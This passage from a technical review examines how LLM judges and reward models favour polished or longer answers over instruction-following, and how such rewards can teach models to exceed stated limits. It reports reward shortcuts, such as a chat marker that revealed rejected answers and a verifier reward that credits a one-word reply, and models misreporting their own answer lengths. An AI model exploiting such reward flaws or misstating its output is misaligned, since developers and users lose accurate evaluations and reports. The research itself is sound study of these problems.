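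Reference answers raised GPT-4's agreement with the annotators from 59.4% to 62.6% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 66.2% to 67.9%. The annotators agreed with one another 67.0% of the time. The smallest Llama judge's agreement fell from 58.7% to 56.8%, possibly because it couldn't use the extra text well.

The benefit also varied by task. For Llama-3.1-70B, agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions whose answers were in a supplied text and from 64.1% to 70.3% on writing tasks such as a poem about tacos, but it fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming. The gain on questions and the drop on brainstorming fit the idea that references work best when there is only one good answer. Writing tasks have many good answers, but a reference might still help there by showing the form that the user wanted.

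Human-written references helped every judge more than references from GPT-4 Turbo did. But when Lyu and colleagues had the judges compare human answers with model answers, every judge strongly preferred the model answers. Lyu and colleagues suggest that judges favor the style of model-written text. If so, a reference the judge wrote itself could strengthen that preference, because the answer closest to the reference may also be the one closest to the judge's own style.

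None of these studies separates the effect of the reference's style from the effect of its content. A tester could do so by rewriting each reference in a different style while keeping its content and length the same. If the judge's choices then changed, the judge would be responding to style.

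## Do judges trained to reason resist polish?

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged LLMBar's adversarial pairs less accurately when it wrote a short explanation before its verdict than when it gave only a verdict. With Rules in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. GPT-4 was an ordinary chat model, but some newer general models reason at length before they reply, and researchers have also trained judges specifically to reason about which of two answers is better. Long reasoning helps judges find mistakes, but there is much less evidence that it helps them reject a polished answer that ignores the instruction.

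### Explaining before choosing

GPT-4's accuracy fell on all four adversarial subsets, with 25 fewer correct choices out of 638 overall. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often favored the better-looking answer more strongly.

This can happen because a language model writes its judgment one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, write the probability of a judgment $j$ with $T$ tokens as

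$$P(j \mid x, y_a, y_b) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(j_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, j_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the answers, and $j_{<t}$ is everything the judge has written before token $t$. The verdict comes last, so it depends on the explanation as well as the answers. Suppose the judge begins its explanation of the Catalonia pair by noting that one answer covers geography, language and the economy. A verdict for the short answer would then fit poorly with that opening. If explanations open this way 30% of the time, and the judge is right in 45% of those cases and 90% of the others, its accuracy is $0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 76.5\%$. These numbers are invented to show how an occasional bad start could produce a drop of this size.

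Explanations may also just make verdicts less stable. With explanations, GPT-4 changed its choice between the two orders on 36 adversarial pairs, up from 25. ChatGPT's positional agreement also fell, from 61.3% to 53.0%, while its accuracy rose from 30.6% to 33.2%. Random errors would push both models' accuracy toward 50%, lowering GPT-4's and raising ChatGPT's. They should not make GPT-4 wrong in both orders more often, but it was wrong in both on 55 pairs, up from 48. This is some sign that explanations pull GPT-4 toward polished answers, though the increase is only seven pairs.

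An explanation can help when it includes work that the judge needs to do, as it did for GPT-4 on the base-10 addition problems.

### General models that reason at length

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. They often revisit an earlier step and change course, which a short explanation leaves little room for. Some models let the user turn this reasoning off, so a tester can measure its effect within the same model.

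Wen and colleagues did this on IF-RewardBench with GLM-4.6 and Qwen-3-32B. They also tried majority voting, in which the judge makes several independent judgments and the most common one becomes its verdict. The table gives the correlation with the correct rankings.

| Judge | Task | Thinking off | Thinking on | Best result with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | Constraint assessment | 0.284 | 0.422 | 0.484 |
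| GLM-4.6 | Overall assessment | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.304 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Constraint assessment | 0.253 | 0.285 | 0.298 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Overall assessment | 0.106 | 0.129 | 0.165 |

For GLM-4.6, thinking helped a lot with constraint assessment and hardly at all with overall assessment. Without thinking, it gained little from having a checklist (0.284 against 0.253). It seems to have used the extra reasoning mainly to check constraints already listed for it. By contrast, thinking helped Qwen-3-32B slightly on both tasks, and the checklist helped it about equally with or without thinking.

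These gains show that the judges got better at detecting violations, but not necessarily at resisting polish, because most IF-RewardBench pairs don't include a worse answer whose polish could mislead the judge.

Voting increased GLM-4.6's correlation by up to 14.7% on constraint assessment and 12.6% on overall assessment, and Wen and colleagues found no further benefit beyond seven votes. If a judge is right with probability $p$ on each independent vote, the majority of three is right with probability

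$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If votes are independent and each is correct with probability $p = 0.7$, a majority of three is correct 78% of the time. At $p = 0.3$, this falls to 22%, and with seven votes it falls to 13%. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes a judge that consistently prefers polish choose the polished answer even more often.

RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, is a more direct test. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) lists scores of 73.7% for DeepSeek-R1, 76.1% for GPT-4o and 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the three, only DeepSeek-R1 is a long-reasoning model. It led in the mathematics and code category with 95.6%, against 88.1% for GPT-4o and 84.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its reasoning helped it find wrong solutions, but it had no advantage on pairs with a lure.

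Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast when they measured how often judges changed their verdict after the order of the answers was swapped. On the harder version of their test, DeepSeek-R1 changed its verdict on 27.6% of mathematics pairs, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, did so on 49.0%. On requests with precise constraints, the rates were nearly equal, at 45.1% and 45.5%. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning, became somewhat more consistent at higher settings. However, a judge that always chose the more polished answer would also be consistent.

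### Training a judge to reason

Guo and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, all train judges by reinforcement learning. Their judges are called RRM, RM-R1 and J1, respectively. The basic method has four steps:

1. The judge receives an instruction and two answers, one of which the training data labels as better.
2. It writes several judgments of the pair, each with its own reasoning and verdict. RM-R1 writes seven.
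3. A program compares each verdict with the label. RRM and RM-R1 earn +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm makes judgments with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, calculates how strongly to encourage judgment $i$ from its reward $r_i$ and the rewards of the whole group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

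If five of seven verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90. After normalization, each right verdict gets +0.63 and each wrong one gets −1.58. If all seven are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the pair provides no training signal. A judge that always chooses the polished answer therefore learns nothing from pairs where that choice is wrong, unless training on other pairs first makes it choose correctly at least occasionally.

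The reward depends only on the verdict, not the reasoning, so a judge that reaches the right verdict by comparing levels of detail gets the same reward as one that checks the answers against the instruction. If the better answer in the training pairs is usually the more polished one, reinforcement learning can teach a judge to write long arguments in favor of polish.

Chen and colleagues found an even simpler shortcut in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a popular training set. In about 30% of its pairs, only the rejected answer contained a special marker that opens a turn in a chat. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, so they removed the pairs.

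J1's reward also accounts for the order of the answers. In one version, the judge earns a point only if it picks the better answer in both orders, which discourages it from favoring one position.

J1's training pairs also come closest to the problem of polished answers that ignore the instruction. Whitehouse and colleagues used 22,000 pairs, and in 17,000 of them the rejected answer came from a language model that altered a real user's request and answered the altered version. Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar's GPTINST subset in much the same way. In the other 5,000 pairs, the rejected answer was a wrong solution to a math problem. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge introduced alongside FollowBenchEval, was trained on the same data with two rounds of DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

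RM-R1 first learns by imitating other models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for just under 9,000 pairs but reached the wrong verdict on about a quarter of them, mainly harder chat requests. Chen and colleagues gave those pairs to OpenAI's o3 with the correct verdicts and had it write reasoning to match. For the hardest chat pairs, RM-R1 therefore imitated reasoning written to support a verdict already given.

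One version of RM-R1, trained from ordinary chat models, also sorts each request into one of two types. For mathematics, code and similar tasks, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria. These steps resemble the reference answers and questions that helped GPT-4 on LLMBar. J1 learned similar steps, including outlining criteria and writing its own reference answer.

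A good rubric doesn't guarantee a sound judgment. In an example that Chen and colleagues present as a success, a user types "symptoms of sickle-cell disease." One answer is a plain list of 11 symptoms. The other introduces the disease, explains seven symptoms and suggests seeing a healthcare provider. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight in its rubric and chose the second answer, partly because it judged vision loss untypical of the disease. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. The longer answer may still be better, but it is also more polished, so the example doesn't show much about whether RM-R1 resists polish.

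### Does the reasoning itself help on Chat Hard?

Training raised RM-R1's Chat Hard score substantially. The table compares versions based on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.8% | 74.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5% | 81.5% |
| With rubrics as well | 93.0% | 82.5% |
| With rubrics and sorting by task | 92.3% | 82.6% |
| Full RM-R1, with imitation first | 95.3% | 83.1% |

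Most of the gain on Chat Hard came from reinforcement learning alone. But training also used tens of thousands of labeled pairs, so the improvement could come from the labels rather than the reasoning.

Guo and colleagues separated the two by training a second judge, DirectJudge, on the same data and from the same starting model as RRM. DirectJudge outputs its verdict immediately.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Mathematics and code |
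|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0% | 69.7% | 79.5% |
| RRM-7B | 87.7% | 70.4% | 90.0% |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1% | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| RRM-32B | 94.7% | 81.1% | 98.3% |

Reasoning improved both judges on mathematics and code. On Chat Hard, it made almost no difference to the smaller judge, and the larger judge scored four points lower with reasoning than without it. That difference is 18 pairs out of 456 and could be chance, so it doesn't establish that reasoning hurts. The result does suggest that RRM's Chat Hard score comes mainly from its training data.

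Voting didn't help much either. With 16 votes per pair, RRM-32B's Chat Hard score rose from 81.1% to 81.4%. RRM-7B gained 1.1 points there, compared with 3.8 on mathematics and code. We would expect this if most mistakes on Chat Hard came from a stable preference or a repeated misreading.

A change in how RRM compares answers may be part of the reason. Guo and colleagues found that the model RRM-32B was trained from tended to analyze each answer separately and then summarize. After training, it switched back and forth between the answers more often. Jeong and colleagues found that analyzing answers separately helped weaker judges on LLMBar, so training may have made RRM-32B less likely to use a helpful method. Nobody has tested this explanation, and part of the evidence for the change comes from counting words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the judge's reasoning.

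Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on Chat Hard, although DeepSeek-R1 was better on the reasoning category. J1's training data probably helped, because in about half of the Chat Hard pairs the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction, as in J1's training pairs. J1 may therefore have learned to recognize this type of mistake without becoming better at resisting polish in general.

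Judges trained to reason don't always score high. JudgeLRM, another reasoning judge, scored 92.9% on Chat but 56.4% on Chat Hard in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

### Polished answers that are wrong

Reasoning judges do much better on RM-Bench, where the worse answer contains an error. In its Hard split, the wrong answer has the richer style, so the drop in score from the Normal split measures how much style misleads an evaluator. All of these scores come from Chen and colleagues.

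| Evaluator | Chat Hard | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard | Drop from Normal to Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 91.0% | 76.1% | 44.8% | 31.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 76.1% | 75.6% | 58.7% | 16.9 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.6% | 71.7% | 59.7% | 12.0 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 83.1% | 80.5% | 70.4% | 10.1 |
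| RM-R1, from a 32B DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 80.3% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 8.7 |

The first two evaluators are reward models that output only a score. They beat RM-R1 on Chat Hard but fell below 50% on RM-Bench when the wrong answer looked better. RM-R1's smallest version lost less than half as much accuracy to style as the similarly sized Skywork model. Most of RM-R1's training pairs come from the Skywork data, including 8,504 intended to counter a preference for length, so those pairs alone probably don't explain its advantage.

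RM-R1's method explains why the two tests can give different results. Once RM-R1 has solved a mathematics problem, it can reject a wrong solution, however well formatted. Solving the problem is less useful when both answers are sensible but only one does what the user asked. Consistent with this, RM-R1's lead was largest in mathematics, where its best version scored 91.8% across the three splits and INF-ORM scored 65.6%. On chat requests, they scored 74.2% and 66.3%. The reward models may also have been helped by familiarity with Chat Hard, which had been part of a public leaderboard since 2024.

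As with Chat Hard, some of RM-R1's advantage over other evaluators may come from its training data or starting model. When Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to output only the verdict, it scored 75.4% overall on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1% for RM-R1. They don't report that version's scores on the Normal and Hard splits, so its sensitivity to style is unknown.

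### Why reasoning judges miss constraints

On IF-RewardBench, the dedicated judges RRM-32B and RM-R1 were barely better than chance. Their correlations in overall assessment were 0.072 and 0.052, equivalent to ranking roughly 53% of pairs correctly. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size, reached 0.178 without special training as a judge. The dedicated judges' correlations were highest when all the constraints were in a single request (0.144 and 0.114) and close to zero when there was a system prompt.

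One possible cause is that these judges learned mainly from questions with correct and incorrect answers. RM-R1's training data gives this some support, since about two thirds of its 72,000 pairs involve reasoning, mathematics or code. The evidence from RRM is less clear. Pairs whose answers a program had checked for correctness made up about an eighth of the training mix for RRM-32B and none of the mix for RRM-7B. The larger share came from the Skywork data, whose labels are preferences, although many of those pairs also concern reasoning or code.

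But correctness data can't be the whole explanation, since all the dedicated reward models that Wen and colleagues tested scored below 0.2, including ones that don't reason. A more likely cause is that few training pairs contain answers that differ only in whether they meet one stated constraint. A judge that is seldom rewarded for noticing a forbidden word or a missing section is unlikely to learn to check for one, however long it reasons. RRM's prompt may also matter, because it lists instruction fidelity alongside helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail, without giving it strict priority as Zeng and colleagues' Rules do.

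J1 and EvalPlanner suggest that different training pairs can help. Whitehouse and colleagues tested both on FollowBenchEval. They counted a judgment as correct only if the judge chose the better answer in both presentation orders, so chance is 25%.

| Judge | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 30.2% | 52.2% |
| Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 40.9% | 54.6% |
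| EvalPlanner | 45.3% | 65.4% |
| J1 | 48.3% | 69.3% |

General reasoning raised the larger model's score by 2.4 points, while J1's training raised it by 17.1. The test's 205 pairs are too few to be sure of the difference between J1 and EvalPlanner, but enough to establish the larger J1's gain over its starting model. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 71.7% and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 62.9%.

The improvement was smaller on the IFEval pairs from Frick and colleagues, where the larger J1 scored 67.3%, up from 62.3% before training. On mathematics pairs, the same training raised its score from 73.1% to 86.0%. A 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek reward model that outputs only a score got 66.0% on the IFEval pairs, nearly matching J1. Neither test includes answers deliberately written to lure the judge into the wrong choice.

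### The missing test for current models

None of these studies tests a current frontier model with thinking on and off on polished answers that ignore the instruction. The controlled comparison between RRM and DirectJudge uses models from 2025, and the ablation on GLM-4.6 and Qwen-3-32B doesn't include such answers.

A suitable test would use two versions of each pair, one in which the answers are equally polished and one in which the answer that breaks the instruction is more polished. The tester would run the same model on both versions with thinking on and off. If $A$ is accuracy, the effect of thinking on resistance to polish is

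$$\big(A_{\text{on}}^{\text{lure}} - A_{\text{off}}^{\text{lure}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{on}}^{\text{equal}} - A_{\text{off}}^{\text{equal}}\big)$$

Suppose thinking raises a judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% on the equally polished pairs and from 50% to 60% on the pairs with a lure. The judge makes fewer mistakes, but polish still lowers its accuracy by 20 points, so the result is zero. If accuracy on the pairs with a lure rises to 75% instead, polish lowers accuracy by only 5 points, and the result is 15 points. Testers can already make this comparison for incorrect answers with RM-Bench's Normal and Hard splits, but they would have to build the pairs for answers that break an instruction.

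## What does a model learn from a reward that ignores instructions?

If a reward rises with detail and ignores word limits, training on it pushes a model toward longer answers, even when the user has set a limit. Researchers have often found that preference training makes answers longer. They have much less direct evidence that it makes models break stated limits. Some models that write long answers by default shorten them when asked.

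### From a wrong ranking to a habit

Training with an evaluator repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to an instruction.
2. The evaluator scores them.
3. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose a user asks a model to explain inflation in no more than 100 words, and the model being trained writes four answers. A hypothetical reward model gives one point per 100 words of detail and ignores the limit. The last column shows the training signal, which is the reward normalized within the group, as in the training of reasoning judges. Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely.

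| Length | Within the limit? | Reward | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 words | Yes | 0.9 | −1.22 |
| 140 words | No | 1.4 | −0.60 |
| 220 words | No | 2.2 | +0.41 |
| 300 words | No | 3.0 | +1.41 |

This reward can do harm without any training if a developer uses it to choose among answers. Of the four answers, it scores the 300-word one highest, which exceeds the limit by the most. If the policy writes each of these lengths a quarter of the time, a single answer meets the limit 25% of the time. The highest-scoring of four sampled answers meets it only when all four have 90 words, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

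Training changes the policy itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The policy that best balances reward $r$ against this penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the chance of the 90-word answer falls from 25% to 7%, and the chance of the 300-word answer rises to 56%. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, these chances are 1% and 80%.

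Best-of-four selection can only return answers that the policy already writes. Training can make answers even longer, because as long answers become more common, the policy is more likely to produce answers of 350 or 400 words, which the reward ranks higher still.

A reward model that penalizes extra length too lightly can teach the same habit. If it subtracts half a point per 100 words over the limit, the four rewards become 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the longest answer still gets the highest reward. If it subtracts two points per 100 words, they become 0.9, 0.6, −0.2 and −1.0, and the ranking reverses. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a simpler rule that subtracts one point for every word over the limit and gives nothing for detail. Under that rule, the four answers would score 0, −40, −120 and −200.

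### Length in early preference training

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from preference training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three datasets. WebGPT has human preferences between answers to open questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with machine-generated preferences.

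Average reward can rise even if no answer of a given length gets better. If short answers earn 1 point and long ones earn 2, a policy that switches entirely from short to long gains a point. To separate this effect, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band:

$$\text{gain not due to length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

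Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\bar r_b$ is the band's average reward.

| Dataset | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which kept answers shorter, 15% of the gain was not due to length. That share was higher on Stack, which may be partly because output length was capped and answers were already close to the cap before training.

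The reward models turned a slight preference for length in their training labels into a strong one. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. When the researchers scored eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The results were also within a point of each other on Stack (59% and 58%) and RLCD (64% and 63%). Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain these results, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy (141 tokens against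 118) but won only 48% of comparisons.

That experiment also compares training with selection. On WebGPT, answers from ordinary PPO averaged 230 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141. On RLCD, PPO's answers were shorter than the selected ones, at 94 tokens against 117. Training therefore doesn't always lengthen answers more than selection does, at least when a penalty limits it.

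These results come from small models and reward models from 2023. Developers now train some reward models on pairs chosen to counter a preference for length. Cao and colleagues found that recent judges weigh constraint satisfaction far more heavily than verbosity. Developers also train models with verifier rewards, which *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) finds effective for teaching them to follow precise constraints.

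Rewards can still push models toward longer answers, though. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, rewards an answer only when it meets a list of requirements. It leaves out desirable but optional requirements because they push the model toward longer answers.

### When the user states a limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, tests whether models keep to stated length limits, which Singhal and colleagues didn't test with their policies. It uses 802 prompts from AlpacaEval, each with an instruction to answer within a word limit. The limit for each prompt was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large had written without a limit, so a good answer of that length was known to exist.

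The table compares how often answers exceeded these limits when the model didn't know about them and when the prompt stated them.

| Model | Limit not stated | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% |

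All the models responded to the length limit, but some of the most capable still broke it often. The Llama 3 models wrote the longest answers when given no limit, yet broke the fewest limits when given one. A habit of writing long answers is therefore weak evidence that a model will ignore a request for a short one.

The researchers then built training pairs in which the preferred answer could depend on the length limit. They started with 3,200 preference pairs from OpenAssistant and dropped those whose answers differed in length by fewer than ten words. From each remaining pair, they made two new ones by adding a limit to the prompt. One limit was loose enough for both answers, so the label stayed the same. The other fell between the two lengths, so the longer answer broke it. If that answer had been the preferred one, the researchers reversed the label.

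Suppose people preferred a 220-word answer to a 90-word one. The longer answer still wins if the instruction sets a limit of 230 words, but loses if the limit is 150. The answers are the same in both cases, so a model can't fit both labels by always favoring the longer one or always favoring the shorter one.

They then used DPO to train on the original and new pairs together. The table gives the share of answers that exceeded a stated limit.

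| Starting model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with added limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The added limits made a large difference to three of the four models. After training with them, the 70-billion-parameter base model still averaged 220 words on prompts without a limit, compared with 211 after ordinary DPO, so it hadn't simply learned to be brief. A version of DPO that penalized length in general led to shorter answers, but they still broke 45.0% of the limits. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original length, the model trained with ordinary DPO broke them nearly every time, while the one trained with added limits broke them less than 10% of the time.

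Training data that favors longer answers doesn't necessarily make a model worse at following length limits. In the original data, the preferred answer was longer in 64% of the pairs that differed clearly in length. Yet ordinary DPO training on that data didn't greatly increase violations for any of the four models, and it reduced them by about 13 points for two.

### Do newer models keep to limits?

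Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on 360 tasks in English and Chinese. They asked for an exact length, a maximum or a minimum, using ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters in Chinese). For a maximum of $L$ and an answer of $\ell$ words, the score is

$$S = \begin{cases}100 & \text{if } \ell \le L\\ 100\,e^{-2(\ell-L)/L} & \text{if } \ell > L\end{cases}$$

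With a 100-word limit, a 110-word answer scores 82 and a 200-word answer scores 14. On maximum limits, o3-mini averaged 99.5, GPT-4o 97.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96.8 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 82.3. Models did worse on very short limits, such as 16 words, where the Llama model scored 52.8 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model scored 70.7.

These scores look much better than the violation rates from the year before, but a model can score well despite many small violations. If 39% of its answers ran 4% over the limit and the rest complied, it would still score 97. Many of the LIFEBench maximums are also easy to meet, since few answers approach 8,192 words. The limits in the AlpacaEval test were tighter because each matched the length of a real answer to the same prompt.

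More recent models vary widely. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked twenty models to turn a packet of documents into a military planning brief of at most 3,000 words. The table shows seven of these models.

| Model | Average length in words | Briefs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
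| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

Across all twenty models, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) were too long, but seven models never exceeded the limit. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a limit, so it too can shorten its answers sharply when asked. Even the shortest brief from Gemini 3.8 Flash was 44% over the limit. The test covers only ten scenarios and one kind of document, so these rates may not hold for shorter requests.

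Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cut off every brief at 3,000 words before grading it, so models gained nothing from writing more. Without the cutoff, the rank correlation between a model's score and the length of its briefs was 0.70 instead of 0.26. Their judge checks for specific content, and a longer brief can include more of it. A developer who used such a score as a reward without enforcing the word limit could therefore encourage models to exceed it, even though the judge gives no credit for style.

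Newer models seem to have improved at following instructions in general. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) tested 13 models on business questions and counted violations of all kinds, including 660 by GPT-5 and 1,121 by GPT-4o. It didn't count length violations separately.

### Experiments that change only the reward

To show that a reward caused a habit, researchers need to train the same policy on the same prompts and vary only the reward. Singhal and colleagues came close to this for answer length in general. They removed some preference pairs so that the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one, trained a new reward model on the rest, and ran PPO again.

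On Stack, balancing the data lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09, and the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, shorter than before PPO. Simulated judges preferred the new policy to the old one 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation (0.67 to 0.62), and answers still grew, from 59 tokens to 82. Answers grew only where the reward still correlated with length, which is good evidence that the reward was driving the growth. On WebGPT, the new reward model was barely better than guessing, and Singhal and colleagues report no policy trained with it.

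*RRM* (2024), unrelated to the reasoning judge of the same name, also compares policies trained with an ordinary reward model to policies trained with a length-balanced one. It measures their answers on AlpacaEval, where only three of the 805 prompts state a length limit, so it too concerns default length.

The closest experiments vary how accurately the reward tracks stated constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with different reward models and measuring how many constraints its answers meet. The reward model that best matched human rankings by number of constraints met also produced the best policy among those of its size. In a separate test, the researchers trained on the reward model alone, without the rule-based checks, and concluded that the checks were crucial for constraints a program can verify. *Beyond the Trade-off*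 (2025) describes a similar test on reasoning models, in which removing the checks also made the trained policy worse.

In an earlier comparison, *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types* (2024) also finds that rewards calculated from the actual word count generally work better for length control than learned rewards.

These studies support the idea that a model trained on a less accurate reward follows instructions less closely. But their learned rewards were built to judge constraints, so none of the studies shows what a model learns from a reward that ignores constraints and favors polish.

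The DPO experiment with added limits reversed some labels and also gave the model thousands of prompts that contained limits. A third version would separate the effects of these two changes by adding the same limits to the same prompts but keeping the original labels. If violations stayed high, the reversed labels would explain the improvement. If violations fell to around 7%, practice with such prompts would be enough to explain it. This version would also directly test a preference signal that ignores the instruction.

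### Other reasons for writing too much

A model may break a word limit because it miscounts the words it has written. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to report the length of their answers. When the limit was short, models tended to exceed it and report fewer words than they had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported counts that matched the instruction even when its answers didn't.

*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, trained four small models with a reward for closeness to a requested length and had them practice counting the words in their own answers. On three length tests, the combined method scored about 21 points higher than the untrained models and 4.6 points higher than the strongest reinforcement learning alternative. Counting practice seems to help, but on these figures, most of the gain is available without it.

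Poor counting also doesn't force a model to exceed a maximum, since it can aim lower. GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 22% below the limit. To test for a counting problem, a developer could give the model an exact word count after each draft and let it revise. If it then complied, poor counting was probably the cause. If it was told that it was 500 words over and still didn't cut the answer, something else would be the cause. Asking the model to restate the limit could rule out forgetting, although *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports that models can recall constraints that their answers break.

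The demonstrations that developers use before preference training could also teach a model to write too much. If most of them are long and few mention a length limit, the model has little chance to learn that a limit should change its answer. The researchers at Meta and New York University note that public training datasets appear to contain few instructions with length limits. A developer could test this explanation by training two copies of a model on the same demonstrations, but adding limits that the answers already meet to the prompts for one copy. The developer would then compare the copies before any preference training.

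Some of the habit may predate fine-tuning. The two base models in the DPO experiment broke 62.6% and 71.6% of stated limits, so a model can break limits before any reward has influenced it. These figures don't show that pretraining taught the models to prefer detail, because base models often fail to stop at the end of an answer, and the smaller one averaged 1,935 words.

Testing the same model after pretraining, after training on demonstrations and after preference training would show when the violations appear. If they rose only during preference training, and rose less when the reward enforced the limit, a reward that ignored the limit would be the likely cause. In the Llama-2-70B base model, violations were already common, and ordinary DPO left them almost unchanged, at 65.8%. For that model, training that ignored limits seems to have failed to correct the violations more than it caused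 them.

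## What goes wrong when the reward checks only the constraints?

If training with a reward that ignores word limits doesn't correct violations, the obvious remedy is to have a verifier calculate the reward. Each training prompt then consists of a request and one or more constraints that a program can check. The reward, $r_{\text{ver}}$, is the share of constraints that the answer meets. This is Wen and colleagues' checklist score, with a program deciding whether each constraint is met.

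In the earlier example about inflation, the 90-word answer meets the 100-word limit and earns 1, while the three longer answers earn 0. But the one-word reply "prices" would also earn 1.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models, reports gains on IFEval and two mathematics tests from rewards of this kind. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, which had already gone through DPO, on a wider range of constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its score on IFBench, their own test of constraints left out of training, rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. On the same prompts, reinforcement learning with verifier rewards reached 89.7% on IFEval, compared with 79.7% for DPO on verifier-labeled pairs.

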